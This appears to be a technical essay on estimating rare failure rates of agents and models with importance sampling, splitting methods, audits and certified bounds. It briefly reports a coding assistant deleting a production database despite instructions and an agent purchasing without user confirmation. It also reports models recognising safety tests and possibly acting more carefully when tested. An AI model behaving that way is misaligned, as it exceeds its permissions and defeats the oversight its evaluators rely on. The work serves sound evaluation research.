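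| Simulated task | Reduction in episodes to find one failure | Episodes for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of three | Direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 198-fold | 750 | 11,000 |
| Humanoid | 3,100-fold | 15,000 | 510,000 |

The reduction for estimating the failure rate was 14-fold for driving and 34-fold for the humanoid. This is far less than the reduction for finding a single failure, because a search can stop once it finds one.

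Uesato and colleagues argue that their results show good coverage of the different failures, because badly undersampling some of them would have made the variance very large. Their accuracy test is too loose to show this. It accepts estimates within a factor of three of the true rate, so an estimator that always missed half the failures would still pass. The method also assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to the failures of its weaker versions. One humanoid agent had learned to handle every starting condition on which it had failed in training, but it still fell from others. For the humanoid, the predictor partly guards against this problem by assigning higher risk to conditions unlike any in its training data.

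An evaluator of language-model agents could try the same approach with an older or smaller model from the same family. The approach would change only the tasks, so the new model could be closed. It is not yet known whether two such models fail in similar enough ways.

### A proposal that responds to the situation

To cover several failure modes, Delecki and colleagues let the proposal depend on the current state. In one of their systems, random pushes could topple an upright pendulum to the left or the right. Their cross-entropy baseline used the same distribution of pushes regardless of the pendulum's state. It learned to push in one direction and never sampled falls in the other. The state-dependent proposal pushed the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning, so it could produce falls in both directions.

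They tested four systems, with ten trials of 50,000 runs for each method. The table gives the average error and the spread between trials:

| System | Steps | Reference rate | Cross-entropy baseline | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | −54% ± 5% | −4% ± 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 100 | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | −22% ± 11% | −2% ± 13% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | −18% ± 50% | −5% ± 27% |
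| F-16 ground avoidance | 200 | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | +63% ± 175% | +6% ± 10% |

The pendulum result closely resembles the earlier example with two failure regions. The baseline missed about half the failures, and repeated trials gave nearly the same wrong estimate. The state-dependent method's errors are so small that uncertainty in the reference estimates limits how precisely they can be measured. Each reference estimate comes from ten million direct runs, which for the pendulum gives about 200 failures and a relative standard error of 7%.

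To train the proposal, Delecki and colleagues counted near misses as partial failures, as the improved cross-entropy method does. They also kept a set of runs and replaced an old run with a new one with a probability that depended on the ratio of their weights. The set gradually came to resemble the real failures, and a neural network learned the disturbances that led to them. The simulator supplied the full state as at most 13 numbers, whereas an AI agent's state includes its conversation, its files and the contents of web pages. An AI agent's near misses are also usually hard to score.

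A state-dependent proposal can still miss a failure mode. The proposal here was a normal distribution at each state, so it had a single peak. If two opposite disturbances in the same state both led to failure, the distribution would have to concentrate on one or spread across the gap between them.

### Which agent failures are rare

Most published failure rates for language-model agents are far too high to require importance sampling. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) report results for a 27-billion-parameter model on about 500 tasks in five business settings, such as retail and banking support. The model succeeded on 46% to 64% of attempts before further training, depending on the setting, and on 54% to 68% afterwards. Direct sampling needs only 150 independent runs to estimate a failure rate of 40% with a relative standard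 error of 10%, but it needs about 10 million to estimate a rate of 10⁻⁵ equally well.

Rabanser and colleagues compare the reliability of agents with the standards of safety-critical industries. The strictest level of one industrial standard requires a dangerous-failure probability below 10⁻⁵, and US aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The researchers tested 15 models released up to mid-2026 and found only small improvements in reliability over 24 months, despite much larger gains in accuracy. Their tests are too small to measure failure rates as low as those standards require. One benchmark has 26 customer-service tasks, each run five times. Even if all 130 runs had succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for new tasks of the same kind would be about 11%, because the runs cover only 26 independent tasks.

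Counting repeated runs on one task as independent draws can make the standard error too small. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks and calculated a standard error of 7.3 percentage points for the success rate. Treating all 400 attempts as independent tasks gave 2.5 points. In importance sampling, ten runs on one task drawn from q share that task's weight, so the evaluator should average their outcomes and count them as one draw.

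Rare-event methods matter more for specific, severe failures than for ordinary errors. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and an agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In their customer-service tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and the most severe ones were rare.

The definition of failure matters because the cross-entropy method fits its proposal to whatever the label measures. In *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), success fell from 91% on tasks that needed two tool calls to 85% on those that needed 14, and to zero at 30. Nearly all the failures at 30 calls were runs that exceeded their budget. The benchmark labelled 849 failures as tool-selection errors, but the agent had made no tool call in any of them, and 838 had hit an output-length limit. A proposal fitted to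 that label would mostly favour tasks that run out of budget.

Extrapolating from short runs is also risky. If errors were independent, a 91% success rate over two calls would imply about 52% over 14, far below the 85% observed. At 30 calls, the budget cut success to zero.

Agent failures may also be too varied for a simple proposal. Kim and colleagues made their largest saving when nearly all failures involved one multiplication. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which builds executable tests from benchmark tasks to discover how agents fail, reports diverse failures across agents and benchmarks. This does not show how failures are distributed in ordinary use, but if they are as varied there, a proposal fitted to a few dozen of them could sample most kinds of failure only through its defensive share.

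### From a scenario grid to real traffic

Even a perfect estimate over a uniform grid of scenarios gives only the failure rate for that grid. Suppose a factor has 100 values, each with a 1% share of the grid, and the overall failure rate is 10⁻⁵. One value accounts for 80% of the failures. If s is that value's share of the tasks, the failure rate is

μ = s · (8 × 10⁻⁴) + (1 − s) · (2.02 × 10⁻⁶)

| Value's share of tasks | Failures with that value | Other failures | Total failure rate |
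|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% (the grid) | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

If the failing value is ten times as common in deployment, the failure rate rises 8.2-fold. It would rise tenfold if that value accounted for every failure.

An evaluator who knows how often each parameter value occurs in deployment can correct the estimate without running the agent again. If a value occurs in 1% of evaluation tasks but 10% of deployment tasks, the evaluator multiplies the weight of each run with that value by 10 and the weight of every other run by 0.91. The deployment shares are also uncertain, and the confidence interval from the weighted runs doesn't include that uncertainty. If a value appears three times in a log of 1,000 requests, for example, its estimated share has a relative standard error of about 58%.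 Reweighting also can't account for tasks that the evaluation's task grid leaves out.

The environment needs a realistic distribution too. Suppose an agent retries a failed call twice, so a run fails only if a call times out three times in a row. If a run makes 100 calls and each attempt times out independently with probability 0.1%, the failure rate is about 10⁻⁷. If the timeouts instead come from outages that last a whole run and affect 0.1% of runs, the failure rate is 10⁻³. Each attempt has the same chance of timing out in both cases, but the failure rates differ by a factor of 10,000.

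O'Kelly and colleagues learned their target distribution from recordings of highway traffic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and their team at OpenAI similarly took real, anonymized conversations with an earlier chatbot model and had a newer one write the next reply. They tested four GPT-5 models on about 1.3 million conversations. When the frequency of a problem changed significantly between models, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests.

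Direct sampling from real traffic still finds few rare failures. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, an evaluator would expect only 13 failures in all 1.3 million conversations. The evaluator could use such a collection, or pool, as the target distribution and learn a proposal over it. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) considers this arrangement for embodied agents such as robots. If the pool is a random sample from a wider distribution, the weighted estimate is unbiased for that distribution when averaged over possible pools, but any one pool may be unrepresentative. For example, if the only failing tasks have a total probability of 10⁻⁵, a pool of 10,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of containing one, and no proposal can find failures that the pool lacks.

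Real conversations also help when an agent behaves differently because it suspects a test, which task weights can't correct. The Decoder reports that a model, when asked, identified standard safety tests as tests at least 98.9% of the time. The agent's terms cancel only if it behaves the same way on a given task in testing as in deployment. If it is more careful when it suspects a test, the evaluator measures the failure rate of a more careful agent than the one deployed.

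### Judges that flag harmless runs

If a judge wrongly flags a share α of successful runs and misses a share β of failures, the measured failure rate is

μ(1 − β) + (1 − μ)α

With μ = 10⁻⁵, α = 10⁻³ and β = 0, the estimate is 1.01 × 10⁻³, about 100 times the true rate. A judge that missed 20% of failures at random would lower the true failures' contribution to the estimate by only 20%, but one that couldn't recognize a particular kind of failure would omit that kind from the estimate.

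Importance weights don't change the average effect of false alarms, but they change how the error varies between evaluations. With a 10% defensive mixture and 10,000 draws, about 1,000 draws come from p, and the judge wrongly flags one of them on average. That run has a weight of up to 10, so it can add as much as 10⁻³ to the estimate. About 37% of evaluations will have no such false alarm and may come close to the true rate, while the rest will be roughly 100 times too high or more. A false alarm can't be distinguished by its weight from a real failure in a region the proposal missed.

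False alarms can also skew the search. If learning starts with 100,000 direct draws, the judge will flag about 100 successful runs and one real failure. The cross-entropy method will then fit its proposal mainly to the judge's mistakes.

Subtracting the false-positive rate α is rarely practical, because the evaluator would need to know α very precisely. If the true failure rate is 10⁻⁵, keeping the resulting standard error to 10% of that rate requires estimating α to within 10⁻⁶. When α is 10⁻³, this takes about a billion runs already known to be successful.

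Checking flagged runs by hand takes much less work. In the final sample, the evaluator can start with the flagged runs with the largest weights, because they affect the estimate most. During learning, the evaluator should check flagged runs before each update. These checks can't reveal failures that the judge missed, so the evaluator also needs to check some runs that passed.

Automatic checks against an answer key can be wrong as well. Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark because the other 24 contained errors such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. A wrong answer key can mark a correct agent as failing on every attempt, and neither repeated runs nor majority votes will correct this. If one task in 100,000 has such a key, a flawless agent will appear to have a failure rate of 10⁻⁵.

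## Checks that work when the true rate is unknown

An evaluator testing a new agent has no reference probability to compare the estimate with, and the weights from one sample can look normal even when the sample misses a whole failure region. Further checks require more searches, more draws from p, or an assumption about where the agent can fail.

### Restarting the search

The evaluator can repeat the whole learning procedure with fresh draws and compare the resulting proposals. If one search finds a given failure region with probability b, then R independent searches all miss it with probability (1 − b)^R. To have a 95% chance of finding the region, the evaluator needs five searches when b is 50%, 29 when it is 10%, and 299 when it is 1%. If five searches agree, the evaluator can therefore rule out a missed region with 95% confidence only if a single search would find it at least 45% of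 the time.

Different searches can agree on an estimate that is too low. In the example with two equally likely failure regions, a search that finds only A and a search that finds only B both give 10⁻⁴, which is half the true rate. The evaluator should compare the failing cases rather than the estimates, by taking each search's failures and calculating q(x)/p(x) with q from each of the other searches. A ratio far below 1 means that the other search's proposal samples that failure far less often than p does. For proposals over tasks, this check takes no new runs.

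When the searches converge on different failure regions, the evaluator can draw a fresh sample from a mixture of their proposals. Suppose four of five searches converge on region A and one on region B, and each proposal supplies a fifth of 10,000 draws. About 8,000 draws land in A with a weight of 1.25 × 10⁻⁴, and about 2,000 land in B with a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Each region contributes 10⁻⁴, so the estimate is the correct 2 × 10⁻⁴, with a relative standard error of 0.75%.

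Restarts can't reveal a weakness that all the searches share. For example, Delecki and colleagues' pendulum baseline missed about half the failures because it pushed in only one direction.

Parulekar and Liu found that repeated runs can agree closely even when their estimates are far off. They ran their method, which searches a model's internal activations, five times on each of 264 tokens with known reference probabilities. Repeated estimates for the same token typically varied by a factor of 1.26 or less, but the standard deviation of the errors across tokens was between 0.7 and 3.1 orders of magnitude. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the logarithm of the error. The sampler's diagnostics also looked normal on runs whose estimates were far too low.

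The main cause of the underestimates appears to be the distribution that the method fits to the activations before searching. For 12 tokens from the hardest set of inputs, the default distribution gave one estimate at least 1,000 times too low. A normal distribution, which has thinner tails, gave 11 such estimates, and a heavier-tailed distribution gave none. Changing the distribution exposed an error that changing the random seed had not, so restarts should also vary the proposal family, the score and the starting cases.

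### Auditing everything outside the learned region

In an audit, the evaluator looks for failures in cases the search did not cover. They first fix a learned region L, such as all cases that are more likely under the proposal than under p. They then draw cases from p, skip those in L, and run the agent on the rest. If p is uniform, the cases they run are a uniform sample of everything outside L.

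Let P_out be the probability under p of a case outside L. After n audit runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the remainder, meaning the total probability of failures outside L, is about

P_out · 3/n

In the two-region example, an evaluator who has found only A needs about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing B. Bounding the remaining failure rate below 10⁻⁶ takes about three million draws without a failure. Skipping A barely reduces the number of draws, because A makes up only 0.01% of the scenarios.

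The evaluator bounds the whole failure rate by adding the remainder bound to an upper limit for the failures inside L. If each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that either is wrong is at most 5%. The 3 in the formula then becomes 3.7.

If the missed failures could be anywhere, choosing the audit cases more cleverly doesn't help find them. Suppose m failing cases are hidden at random among M equally likely ones. Until a test finds a failure, all untested cases remain equally likely to fail, so any n distinct tests miss all m failures with a probability of about (1 − n/M)^m. With B's 100 scenarios hidden among a million, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 29,500 distinct tests. Without further assumptions, ruling out missed failures therefore takes about as many tests as direct sampling.

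The draws that helped define L can't count towards the audit, because the evaluator chose L to include their failures. If the audit finds a failure and the evaluator enlarges L to include it, the new region needs a fresh audit.

Draws that a defensive mixture takes from p can count toward the bound on the remainder if the evaluator fixed L beforehand and recorded which draws came from p. With λ = 0.1, 10,000 final draws include about 1,000 from p, which bound the remainder at 3 × 10⁻³. Kim and colleagues' largest final samples have a million draws, so they would include about 100,000 from p at that λ. With fresh answers and no failures outside L, those would give a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵.

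Knowing where the agent cannot fail is much more useful. If the evaluator could prove that 99% of the target distribution was safe, P_out would fall to 1%. The audit would then need 30,000 clean runs, instead of three million, to bound the remainder below 10⁻⁶.

### Using passing runs to prove safety

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, get such knowledge by assuming orthogonal monotonicity, which means that making a failing condition more extreme never makes it safe. So if a run passes, every milder condition passes too. For example, suppose that more timeouts and more files always make an agent's task harder. If the agent succeeds with 5 timeouts and 40 files, it would also succeed with fewer of either, so one run is enough to cover all 246 combinations of 0 to 5 timeouts and 0 to 40 files.

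The method has three steps:

1. Run the system under conditions drawn from across the whole space.
2. Mark every condition milder than a passing run as safe. Everything left over forms an outer set, which contains all the failures and some safe conditions.
3. Estimate the probability of the outer set by importance sampling. This is an upper bound on the failure rate, apart from sampling error.

The last step doesn't run the system at all, since it only has to check whether each draw belongs to the outer set.

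Efficient sampling needs a separate proposal component at each dominant point, which is roughly the most likely condition in one part of the set. An outer set built directly from passing runs has a jagged edge with thousands of dominant points. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network classifier with a simpler boundary, then shift that boundary until every condition classified as safe was already proved safe. In a simulated car-following test with 15 random variables, this reduced the number of dominant points from 5,644 to 42.

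Their theory also assumes that p is a normal distribution, although they say it extends to other light-tailed distributions. The outcome must be fixed for given conditions, because an erratic agent can pass once by luck and still fail under milder conditions. Monotonicity may be reasonable for timeouts or workload, but it fails for arithmetic, where a model can get 35 × 43 wrong and a larger product right. A single failure under milder conditions than a recorded pass refutes monotonicity, but finding no such failure doesn't prove it.

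Arief and colleagues aim only for an upper bound on the failure rate because they think black-box methods, including cross-entropy, can badly underestimate the rate without any warning. Their argument uses a normal variable with failures at both ends. Suppose a standard normal variable fails above 4 or below −3, and the proposal is a normal distribution centred on 4 with the same variance. Failures below −3 are 43 times as likely as those above 4, but the proposal produces one only about once in 800 billion draws. The estimate therefore settles near 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, while the true rate is 1.4 × 10⁻³. They prove that the number of draws needed to avoid this error must grow exponentially as both thresholds move outwards.

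A misleading score can steer a search towards a less likely failure region. In one demonstration, the failure regions are two circles in a plane. The score divides the distance to the less likely circle by 100, so even distant points look like near misses of it. Raising the threshold in stages draws the search towards that circle and away from the more likely one. The cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting, which copies promising samples from stage to stage, both gave estimates that were much too low.

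In a separate test with two dominant points and a failure rate of 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴, the cross-entropy method found only one and estimated about half the true rate, yet it reported a relative error below 1%. Arief and colleagues' upper and lower bounds contained the true rate at every level of rarity they tested.

### A bound that allows for a bad proposal

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, certify an upper bound without assuming anything about the shape of the failure region. They train a model to predict where a control system will fail, and build a "surrogate" distribution over that area. A share λ of the final draws comes from p, which they call the nominal distribution, and the rest come from the surrogate. This is a defensive mixture, so no weight exceeds 1/λ. With probability at least 1 − β,

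μ ≤ μ̂ + √(2V · ln(2/β)/N) + 7 · ln(2/β)/(3λ(N − 1))

Here V is the sample variance of f · w. The bound holds for any number of draws, even if the surrogate misses a failure region, as long as the evaluator fixes the surrogate before drawing the final sample.

For the two-region run that missed B, with λ = 0.1 and 10,000 draws, this formula gives a 95% upper bound of 8.7 × 10⁻³, which is correct but more than 40 times the true rate. Nearly all of the bound comes from the last term, which stays the same even when no draw fails. With λ = 0.5, that term falls below 10⁻⁶ only after 17 million draws. Direct sampling needs only three million runs with no failures to give a 95% upper bound of 10⁻⁶.

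Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on much more common failures. A simulated quadrotor drone left its permitted height range in about 1.37% of runs. With a million draws, λ = 0.85 and β = 10⁻⁶, their upper bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from direct sampling, even though the surrogate had missed some failures. If the true rate had been 10⁻⁵, the bound's last term, which allows for unseen failures, would alone have been four times that rate with the same settings. A good surrogate makes V small but can't reduce this last term.

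The certificate also depends on the simulator matching the real system and on p matching real operating conditions, as DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* points out. One of the method's developers works at DNV.

### A second estimator

Another check is to estimate the same rate with a method that has different weaknesses. The easiest comparison is between Reichherzer and colleagues' reweighted and extrapolated estimates, which come from the same batch. A large gap between them is a warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because both use the same failing outputs and neither can account for a kind of failure missing from the batch.

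Splitting methods are a more independent check because they need no proposal. They copy partial runs that are approaching failure and drop some of the others, as in the weighted ensemble of Liu and colleagues. For example, suppose failure is the last of five stages, 10% of runs reach the first stage, and 10% of the runs at each stage reach the next. The failure rate is then 0.1⁵, or 10⁻⁵. The evaluator starts 1,000 runs, keeps the roughly 100 that reach the first stage, copies them until there are 1,000 again, and continues to the next stage. At best, these 5,000 partial runs give a relative standard error of 21%. Direct sampling would need 2.2 million complete runs to match that.

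In practice, copies of a run share its earlier steps, so a few early runs can determine the whole estimate. To split the run of an agent that uses tools, the evaluator must save and restore the agent's files, databases and the rest of its environment so that the copies don't interfere.

Liu and colleagues published results for their Weighted Ensemble method in October 2026. They estimated the probability that a 33-million-parameter story-writing model would produce a toxic story, which direct sampling put at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The best way of grouping partial stories used the model's activations early on and a toxicity score later, and it was 2.16 times as efficient as direct sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout was 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling, and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient. An evaluator may not know beforehand which grouping is efficient.

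Even with the best grouping, a single estimate from 14,336 samples had a standard deviation of about 1.6 times the true rate. The average of 40 estimates came within 5% of the reference, but the reference is based on only about 13 toxic stories, so it has a relative standard error of 28%.

They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, with 1,024 samples per estimate. For three categories with reference rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, the averages of five estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' importance-sampling method.

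Weighted Ensemble showed its clearest advantage when Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxicity after sampling. For one story prompt, this raised the reference rate from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Weighted Ensemble estimates that used activations for grouping stayed within 2% of the new rate, while estimates from two proposal-based methods were about 60% too low. An evaluator can test a learned proposal the same way, by widening the definition of failure and checking whether the two estimators still agree.

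GA-AMLS, the multilevel method Parulekar and Liu published in July 2026, splits internal activations instead of partial outputs. It starts with 2,000 activations and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice. At every level it keeps the highest-scoring 40%, copies them to get back to 2,000, and moves the copies through 900 small random steps. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each level, so estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels.

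On small models with one, two and four layers, two importance-sampling methods that search over input text often returned estimates of zero. Under a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, their average losses were 9 to 26 times that of GA-AMLS. GA-AMLS took roughly three to seven times as long per estimate. Because its estimates can also be a thousand times too low, Parulekar and Liu describe its results as diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate.

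Agreement between two estimators is convincing only if they don't depend on the same assumption. In Arief and colleagues' example with two circles, cross-entropy and splitting both went wrong because they relied on the same score.

### What to report

A reader can't judge a tail estimate from the rate and its confidence interval alone. The table lists what else a report should contain, filled in for the two-region run that missed B:

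| Item | Entry for this run |
|---|---|
| Target distribution p | Uniform over one million scenarios |
| Proposal q | Uniform over the 100 scenarios in region A, learned from a pilot of 10,000 draws |
| Defensive share λ | 0.1 |
| Final draws | 10,000, of which about 9,000 failed |
| In-event ESS | About 9,000 |
| Largest weight's share of the failure weight | 0.01% |
| Estimate and 95% interval | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, plus or minus 0.7% |
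| Restarts | None |
| 95% upper bound on the remainder | 3 × 10⁻³, from about 1,000 draws from p |

Every row down to the interval looks excellent, but the last two rows show that nobody repeated the search and that failures outside region A could be 30 times as common as those inside it. An accurate summary would be "about 10⁻⁴ in region A, and no more than 3 × 10⁻³ elsewhere".

If there were restarts, the evaluator should describe the failures found in each one and state whether the proposal family or score changed between them. The evaluator should also count all search and final samples, including any discarded.
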